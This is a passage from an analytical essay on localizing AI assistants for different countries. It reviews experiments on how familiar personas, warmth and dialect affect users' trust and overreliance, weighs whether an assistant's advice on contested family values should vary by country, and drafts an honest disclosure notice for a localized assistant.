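The test needs errors that participants could catch but might miss. If nobody could catch them, a high acceptance rate shows only that the questions were hard, and if everybody catches them, the test can't show whether familiar presentation affects trust.

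Researchers need about 170 responses to wrong advice for each presentation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 40% to 55%, even if every response comes from a different person.

Many studies leave out part of this design. Some measure only how much people say they trust the assistant, and others record which advice people accept without separating correct advice from incorrect advice. These studies can show that familiarity raises or lowers trust, but not whether the change is warranted.

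### Sixty-one health workers in Rajasthan

The strongest evidence that a familiar voice can cause overreliance comes from *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026), which tested 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers, known as ASHAs, are women who advise families in their own communities on topics such as vaccination and childbirth. The participants averaged 15 years in the job, and none had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

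The researchers made screenshots of WhatsApp conversations with four bots that gave the same information in different ways. Asked when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the neutral bot said at birth, or within a year if the child missed it. A second bot said that 84% of ASHAs in the area gave it at birth. A third spoke as a fellow worker and attributed the answer to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area". The fourth cited Health Department guidelines.

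Each worker first chose between the bots in pairs. The fellow-worker bot won 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the Health Department bot won 11. Workers said that using the fellow-worker bot felt like talking to another ASHA. Some would ask it about menstruation or family planning, which they found embarrassing to raise with a doctor or an official bot. This is a benefit of familiarity, because workers can get advice on questions they might otherwise not ask.

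Each worker then read four questions with a bot's answer to each and said whether she would follow it. Two questions had a clear answer in the official protocol. The other two were more ambiguous because the protocol clashed with local realities, such as a family opposing a hospital birth. About half of the bot's answers were wrong. These are the results for the clear cases, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

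| Bot's voice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 26 points |
| What most ASHAs do | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 30 points |
| Fellow worker | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | −15 points |
| Health Department | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 81 points |

In the ambiguous cases, workers accepted all 16 wrong answers from the fellow-worker bot, compared with 8 of 15 from the neutral bot and 1 of 14 from the Health Department bot.

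The interviews suggest how this happened. One worker read that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't get it later. She had never heard of this rule, but the bot said an ASHA from her own health centre had given the same advice, so she assumed it was an update she hadn't been trained on. Another said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew, so she spotted the mistake.

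The groups are small, so the results should be read cautiously. In the clear cases, overreliance was significantly higher for the fellow-worker bot than for the neutral one (p = 0.025), but the difference in calibrated trust was not significant (p = 0.095). The fellow-worker bot's negative score therefore doesn't show that workers were drawn to wrong advice. It would have been positive if two more workers had accepted the bot's right advice. The Health Department bot did significantly better than the neutral one on both measures.

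The paper reports the same coefficients and p-values for the ambiguous cases as for the clear ones, which must be an error. In the clear cases, the odds of accepting wrong advice were 9 to 1 for the fellow-worker bot and 1.25 to 1 for the neutral one. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1.97, which matches the paper's coefficient. This calculation fails for the ambiguous cases because 16 acceptances out of 16 make the odds infinite. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.002 for 16 of 16 against 8 of 15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

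A bigger problem for localizers is that the fellow-worker bot combined a familiar manner with invented testimony. "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said" implies that a colleague who knows the area vouches for the advice, which would be a good reason to listen if it were true. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly argue that trusting a colleague's word usually serves these workers well, and that the danger lies in a bot that copies the colleague's voice without being accountable to anyone. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the testimony and the friendly tone. An assistant with a local name and no such testimony might cause much less overreliance.

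### Warmth without a witness

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. Its 199 participants took a quiz of six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the other half had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web.

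Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also nearly doubled the odds that they would agree with a right one, but that result just missed significance (p = 0.057). So people seem to have become more willing to accept whatever the chatbot suggested, without becoming noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth had no detectable effect on how often people found the right answer. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The analysis also adjusts for opinions people gave after seeing the chatbot's answer, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Warmth could have influenced those opinions, so the size of warmth's effect is uncertain.

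Being able to check answers didn't prevent overreliance. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often participants consulted them, but a study by Degachi and colleagues of 57 people searching for health information found signs that a persona can affect how often people open the sources.

Emojis and praise aren't specific to any country, but many localizations include warmth, and Claude's answers already tend towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic. If the quiz result carries over, users who write in those languages might agree with the assistant slightly more often, even if it has no local persona.

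### When a familiar voice lowers trust

Experiments in which a chatbot imitates the way a group speaks have mostly found no gain in trust, and sometimes a loss. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people familiar with queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One chatbot offered suggestions in standard American English and another in the participants' own variety. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

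Speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions from the chatbot that used standard English (Cohen's d = 0.12) and trusted it slightly more (d = 0.19). Among queer slang speakers, trust didn't differ between the chatbots. According to the paper's abstract, they too relied more on the standard English chatbot, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). They felt more as if they were dealing with someone when the chatbot used slang, so that feeling doesn't necessarily come with greater trust.

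Some participants enjoyed the imitation, while others found it forced or mocking. One disliked the idea of an AI using African American English, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". A national persona could cause the same offence if people in the country suspect that foreigners wrote it.

The statistical comparison covers only the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the imitation, so it doesn't show how dialect affects people who don't notice it. Basoah and colleagues also didn't separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so the lower reliance could mean that people avoided some errors or that they turned down good suggestions.

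A master's thesis from a Taiwanese university, *Code-Switching Behaviour of AI Chatbots and Its Effects on Trust* (Wong, 2026), reports a similar result for Hong Kong, where people often mix Cantonese and English in one sentence. Participants consulted a chatbot about public housing, and those whose chatbot did not mix the languages trusted it more. They also rated it as more rational, more honest and even more empathetic. Wong suggests that people expect formality from an adviser on an official matter. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only one topic, so it can't show whether mixed language would do better in a chat about films.

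Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, cite earlier evidence that people are more likely to change their behaviour after interacting with a virtual agent of their own ethnic background. They showed 494 Black American women a chatbot that encouraged breast cancer screening. In four versions, the chatbot was a Black woman called Ebony, who was either a doctor or a cancer survivor and had either a polite or a direct style. The fifth version had no name, face or personal style.

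The polite doctor scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, and the version without a persona scored 3.53 (p = 0.04). But the test across all five versions found no significant difference (p = 0.29), so this comparison is weak evidence. It also can't separate the effect of Ebony's ethnicity from the effect of her profession or of having a face. Many participants liked seeing a Black woman, but some saw a stereotype. One was uncomfortable with "Dr. Ebony" and thought "Dr. Melissa" would have been just as effective.

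The widest comparison is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). Its two studies covered 3,500 people in ten countries, but only the second, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied how human the chatbot seemed. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a local name, a human emoji instead of a robot one, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm, sociable manner.

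Participants then played a game for money. They had 100 points and could send some to the AI, which received three times that number and decided how many to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. They wrote more messages to the humanlike version, so they engaged with it more without trusting it more.

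The effects seemed to vary by country. Self-reported trust rose in Brazil. In Japan it fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the sociable conversation. These results are exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance alone.

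The game also doesn't measure whether people would follow advice. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so the amount they sent reflects how generous they expected it to be. And a humanlike chatbot isn't necessarily a local one. Even the plainest version used the participants' language, so the experiment can't show how using that language affects trust.

### The speaker people would normally ask

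These results are easier to reconcile if people trust the kind of speaker they would normally ask than if familiarity always works in the same way. ASHAs with a question usually call another ASHA before a supervisor. Someone with a question about public housing in Hong Kong would probably expect an answer from an official. In the video quiz, sharing a participant's dialect did not help the chatbot see the woman's watch.

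The explanation is untested, because none of these experiments varied both the speaker and the task. In the Indian study, though, one new ASHA said she hardly knew her colleagues yet and found it easier to follow the department's guidelines. She still accepted advice in an ambiguous case because the bot said another local ASHA did it that way. Uncertainty may therefore lead people to rely on a familiar speaker they wouldn't otherwise prefer.

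If this is right, a localized persona will have more influence on some subjects than on others. People take a quarrel with a mother-in-law to friends and relatives, so a friendly local voice could influence them a lot there, and less on a question about tax. South Korea's planned public services are supposed to help with both everyday life and public administration, and one persona may not suit the two. A company should test each kind of task separately with people from the country, including questions whose answers those people are least sure of.

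### Advice that has no right answer

Researchers can't mark "take the job" as an error in response to the woman's question, but they can still measure how much the assistant influences her.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this in *Personalized to Persuade* with an invented dispute about public money. They told 407 people in Britain about a city that wanted to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The arguments were the same for everyone, but the assistant was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it explained the arguments in terms of their work, studies or hobbies.

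Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Of those who had first rejected it, only 9.5% switched to approving it. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on these decisions or on trust. The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. With warmth alone or tailoring alone, the drop was about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, and with both it was about as large as with the plain assistant.

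So the assistant had a lot of influence without any familiarity. A company that removes a local persona to avoid undue influence may leave most of that influence in place. But participants had nothing at stake in the invented city, and a user's hobby is not the same as their culture. Someone deciding whether to leave a parent might respond differently to an assistant that seems to share their background.

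A test of that would randomly assign the recommendation as well as the presentation. Half of the participants would read advice to stay with the father and half advice to take the job, from either a plain assistant or Ji-woo. For each presentation, the assistant's influence is

influence = P(choose to stay | advised to stay) − P(choose to stay | advised to go).

If this is larger for Ji-woo, the persona gives the assistant more influence over people's value judgments. Whether that influence is warranted depends partly on what people believe about the assistant, so researchers should ask them what they expect it to recommend before they see any advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant recommends staying in 20 out of 100 trials, with or without the persona. If 30% of people expect the plain version to recommend staying and 65% expect Ji-woo to, the persona has given people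 a false idea of the assistant's values.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues came closest to asking this. Their participants rated how well the AI's values matched their own, and making the chatbot more humanlike didn't change the ratings. This is some evidence against the worry that a persona misleads people. But participants talked with the chatbot about food for only a few minutes, which gave them little reason to think about its values, and the experiment varied how human the chatbot seemed, not how local. None of the other experiments described here measured what values people attributed to the assistant. A company could add that question to its own user tests at little cost, and use it to check whether a notice that only the assistant's manner is local corrects the false belief that its values are local too.

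## Deciding which judgments may differ and what users are told

A company must decide which of its assistant's judgments should differ between countries before it can write an honest notice. It can't make that decision by experiment. A tester can report whether an assistant gives the woman with the hospital offer the same advice in Seoul as in Ohio, but whether giving the same advice is a fault depends on how an assistant ought to handle questions on which people disagree.

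### The case for one stance everywhere

Piper's informal test in six languages found mostly uniform and liberal answers, and Piper welcomes the uniformity. Piper thinks an assistant is right to say that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son does, including when the user writes in Hindi. Some researchers describe these liberal answers as a bias that developers should correct. Piper, who rejects cultural relativism, replies that people who want a sexist AI can train one themselves.

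Piper also wants people to share one reality. Users of X often ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true, and the answers Piper sees usually keep them in that shared reality. If assistants told each country what it already believed, people in different countries would lose that common understanding of what is true. An assistant that adapts to a country may also adapt to its government. When the question was in Chinese, DeepSeek tried to dissuade Piper's hypothetical protester from going, which few people would consider respect for Chinese culture.

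These arguments are convincing for the cases they start from, but they don't apply to the hospital offer. A neighbour who thinks the woman should stay but accepts that the choice is hers isn't denying her any right. A shared reality only requires people to agree on the facts, and two sisters can agree on how lonely their father is but disagree about which of them should move back. Piper also grants that no AI is neutral and that anyone who removes some of its biases will introduce others, so a stance that an assistant takes everywhere still reflects somebody's views.

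A better argument for uniformity on such questions is that the woman can already hear the local view from her aunts, while an assistant that disagrees may give her the only outside opinion she gets. This is persuasive for one woman but less so for millions, because an outside opinion that reaches a whole country every day also puts pressure on people.

### The case for adapting to the population

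People who want assistants to adapt are worried about this pressure. If enough people in Lagos and Seoul take the same advice about parents, family life there may change without anyone in either city having had a say. No one elsewhere deliberately chose that advice either. It came largely from the text the models learned from and the tastes of the people who rated their answers, whereas a country that adapts its assistant at least makes a choice.

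The woman may also face consequences for leaving that a woman in Ohio wouldn't, such as gossip or a family that stops calling. But these are facts about her surroundings, so an assistant can warn her about them without changing its view of what daughters owe their fathers.

The main difficulty is that people within a population disagree. In the invented country, 30% of people would tell the woman to take the job, and an assistant that adopts the majority's view would disregard theirs in every conversation. Majorities can also be unfair to minorities. Piper reports that only 12% of World Values Survey respondents strongly agreed that people who dress, act or identify as the opposite sex should be treated just like anyone else. An assistant that based its stance on such figures would be least willing to defend those people where they most needed it.

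Bravansky and colleagues would still adapt AI systems to local values, but they want developers to ask people which values matter for a particular system and let users shape how they interact with it. They object to taking a country's values from a standard survey and imposing them on a model, because people's values depend on what a system is for. For example, attitudes to military AI differ sharply between countries, and marginalized communities sometimes trust medical AI more than researchers expected. A woman who tells a survey that family comes first may still want a careers assistant to advocate for her career. This approach is an improvement, but it doesn't tell a developer what to do when people in one country want different things from the same assistant.

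### The case for following the user

The obvious reply is to ask the user. A national average supports only a guess about the woman, and she can correct it in one sentence. Asking protects the dissenting 30%, immigrants, and anyone else the average describes badly. It also fits OpenAI's newest rules. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for the person's. An assistant would be doing this if it concluded from the woman's nationality that she wants to stay.

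Many people describe their situation and ask what to do without stating their values, so the assistant still needs a starting position. An adviser who only repeats the user's own views also isn't much use. OpenAI says the model may raise facts the user has overlooked, or a regret she might feel later, as long as it doesn't treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a choice she has made.

Following the user's stated values works best when the user is free to choose and will bear most of the consequences. It is harder to justify when other people's interests are at stake. A father who says he values obedience above everything might ask how to make his daughter give up university, but the education is hers. Stated values can also come from the very situation the user needs help with. In one of Piper's questions, a woman whose husband has hit her asks whether it was her fault. Even if she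 added that a good wife doesn't complain, the assistant shouldn't tell her that it was.

### What pluralism could mean

Research on *pluralistic alignment*, or how an AI system can serve people who disagree, makes these positions more precise. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton pluralist* model presents the full range of reasonable answers. A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A *distributional* model gives each answer about as often as a given population would.

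Most of the survey comparisons in this field use something like the distributional standard. It suits a model that has to simulate a poll, but it is a strange standard for giving advice. A distributional assistant would tell 70 women in 100 to stay and 30 to go, but chance would decide which advice each woman got, and she might hear the opposite if she asked again the next day. The split should come from differences between the women. If an assistant asks each woman what she feels she owes her father and advises her accordingly, its advice across the country may well be close to 70 and 30, even with no survey data in the prompt.

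The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true morality and build it in. An assistant that asks first does well by this standard, because a daughter who would stay and a daughter who would leave could both accept it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later argued that the norms of good conversation depend on its purpose, so a fair rule for summarizing the news needn't apply to family advice.

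### What developers and governments require

OpenAI's red lines apply to every deployment of its models, including those for governments. In its February 2026 statement on localization, OpenAI prohibits anyone from using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode participation in civic processes. An assistant built on these models should therefore refuse if a government asks it to discourage a minority from voting.

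OpenAI makes stricter promises about the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it promises to tell users in every affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to mark any information it adds.

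These promises don't bind OpenAI's customers. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) encourages developers who build on its models and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer rules, but doesn't require them to. Estonia's school app began as part of OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions, so the consumer rules are probably optional for the app too. Students may reasonably assume that the promises made for ChatGPT also cover an app based on it.

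How easily a localized prompt can change an answer depends on the authority OpenAI gives each rule. Hints in the context can override a *guideline*. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a *user-level default*. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, lists tone as a guideline and objectivity as a user-level default. A message in Korean is a hint, so by these rules it can change the assistant's tone but not its point of view. A company that builds on the model can still change the point of view with an explicit instruction. OpenAI promises only that it won't use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own consumer products.

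A rule about facts doesn't fully settle what an assistant should recommend when values are contested. Two answers to the woman could fairly present the same facts about her father, the job and the train fare, in the same order and at the same length, and recommend opposite things. The rule excludes an answer that mentions only the reasons to stay, but it would allow both of these. OpenAI concedes in the March post that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make on ethical questions. In its February statement, OpenAI includes cultural values among the things a locally relevant AI should reflect, but it doesn't explain which values or who should choose them.

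OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The rule on localization seems to have survived. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged, and the 2025 section with that title promises that localization won't override anything above a guideline. Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks people want to hear.

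OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, which leaves more room for local manners, and added a default that the model should follow relevant social norms. Taking off one's shoes at the door is clearly such a norm. "Daughters don't leave their widowed fathers" is a social norm too in many places, and if the default covered it, local values could enter the assistant's advice as if they were manners. The rule against inferring a perspective weighs against applying the default this way, and it seems the safer guide. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a company still has to test what its assistant does.

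The 2025 version of the promise has a potentially large exception for legal compliance. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public there to uphold "core socialist values". Such a law prescribes an outlook as well as limiting which facts an answer can include. OpenAI's promise to mark omissions and additions was written for pieces of information. If a country that OpenAI serves passed a similar law, the company could mark every missing fact and still leave users unaware that the law had shaped the advice.

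Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no comparable rule on localization. It describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't sure how much of the variation it has measured is desirable. Some of it may suit a language's conversational norms, and some may mean that Claude serves certain speakers less well. Anthropic thinks that settling this would require understanding and weighing the views of the people who speak each language, and it suggests asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions. In the meantime, Hindi speakers get a version of Claude's values that nobody deliberately chose for them.

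### Sorting the cases

Each of the three positions works for only some questions, so a company can sort questions first and then decide what may differ. One message often raises several kinds of question, so the company should sort its parts separately, starting with the top row of this table.

| Kind of question | How to recognise it | What may vary by country | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
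| Rights or safety | A bad answer could endanger someone or help one person deny another a basic right | Helplines, legal remedies, how to raise the subject | The stance |
| Local fact and law | A reliable reference or a local lawyer could settle it | The facts, and any recommendation that depends on them | Accuracy, and a mark wherever the law forces an omission |
| Contested values | Informed people would still disagree | The starting position, if the company has chosen a local one openly | Fair treatment of both sides, and respect for what the user says matters |
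| Etiquette | The recommendation is the same either way | Tone, forms of address, the order of considerations | The recommendation and every important warning |

Etiquette is the easiest to get wrong without noticing. In the March post, OpenAI tells its model to be polite without telling white lies that amount to flattery. The Hindi answer about the bakery can be gentle, but it still has to mention the rent.

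The top row raises the question of who decides what counts as a right. People who think sons should go to university first may well call this a contested value. A company can answer them without relying on its own opinion, because nearly every government has ratified the United Nations convention that promises women equal access to education. No treaty with similar support mentions homosexuality, so a company can't settle every case this way. It can still treat much of the gay son's case as a matter of safety, since a teenager whose parents throw him out is in danger in any country. It has to decide the rest itself and admit that it has done so.

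Local law can also conflict with the top row. Where the law punishes homosexuality, the parent needs to know that, because telling a relative or a teacher that the son is gay could put him at risk. The law affects how the parent should protect him, but it gives the assistant no reason to tell the parent to reject him.

### The hospital offer, sorted

As the woman describes it, her situation raises no question of rights or safety, because her father has asked her not to go and she is free to refuse. If she adds that her brother has hidden her identity papers to keep her at home, the assistant should tell her, whatever country she is in, that he has no right to do so and give her the local number to call.

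The assistant can then look up whether she could take leave if her father fell ill, what companionship or home help his town offers, and whether the hospital lets new staff start late. Some countries, including Singapore, let elderly parents claim financial support from their children. The assistant should mention that law to a user in Singapore if money comes up, but it doesn't decide the matter, because her father is healthy and has asked for her company.

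The company can adapt the etiquette freely. In Korean the assistant can use respectful verb endings and speak of the father before the job.

What remains is how much weight his loneliness should have against work she has wanted for years. The assistant could answer:

> "Your father is well, but he would spend most evenings alone. You have wanted this post for years and may not get another chance soon. People who love their parents choose differently here. Which would you find harder to live with in five years, having gone or having stayed?"

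If she replies that she couldn't forgive herself for leaving, the assistant should help her stay, for instance by drafting a letter that asks the hospital to keep her in mind. If she replies that she would resent her father, it should help her accept the hospital's offer and plan her visits. In the first case, the assistant shouldn't open with a lecture on independence. In a comparable example from OpenAI's March post, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

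She may also say that the hospital wants an answer by Friday and ask for a straight recommendation. Refusing again would be unhelpful, so the assistant needs a default position on parents and careers. A company that has consulted nobody should keep the same default in every country and have the assistant present it as one view. The drawback is that the advice she gets may lean towards American or European values. But a company that guesses at local values from an average or a stereotype will also make errors, and users will find them harder to notice because the advice sounds familiar.

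A local default is defensible when people in the country have helped to choose it and others can inspect the choice. Estonia's rule that students should work towards an answer comes fairly close to meeting this standard, since Estonian psychologists wrote down what they count as good tutoring. Nobody seems to have done the same for advice about parents. A panel could do so using the participatory methods that researchers have proposed for national constitutions. Where the panel remains divided, the assistant should go back to presenting both views.

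### A truthful notice

Suppose a company has localized only the manners and facts of its assistant Ji-woo, and its tests found no change in the recommendations. It could tell users:

> "Ji-woo is an AI assistant. We have adapted its language, manners and information about laws and services for Korea, but not its views. When you ask what you should do, its advice may reflect values that you or the people around you don't share. You can tell it what matters to you, or ask it for the case against its advice. If the law requires us to leave something out, we will say so in the answer."

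In the third sentence of this notice, "We have not adapted its views" describes what the company intended, but users will take it to mean that the views are the same. The company should therefore compare the recommendations that Ji-woo and the default assistant give in Korean before it publishes the notice. If they differ on family questions for reasons nobody understands, an honest version would read, "Its advice about family sometimes differs from that of our general assistant. We did not plan this and are studying it."

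A company that has changed the values on purpose needs to be more specific. "Reflects Korean values" is too vague to be accurate, since Koreans disagree with one another. It would be better to write, "When you ask for a recommendation about ageing parents, Ji-woo gives more weight to living near them than our general assistant does." The company should also say who chose this and when, how users can switch it off, and which law required the change, if one did.

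The company should also tell users whose model they are using, particularly when a local brand runs on a foreign one. Since few people reread a welcome screen, it should repeat a short line such as "This is one view. Ask for another." beside any recommendation on a contested question. It shouldn't then contradict that line by advertising Ji-woo as a friend who thinks the way Koreans do.
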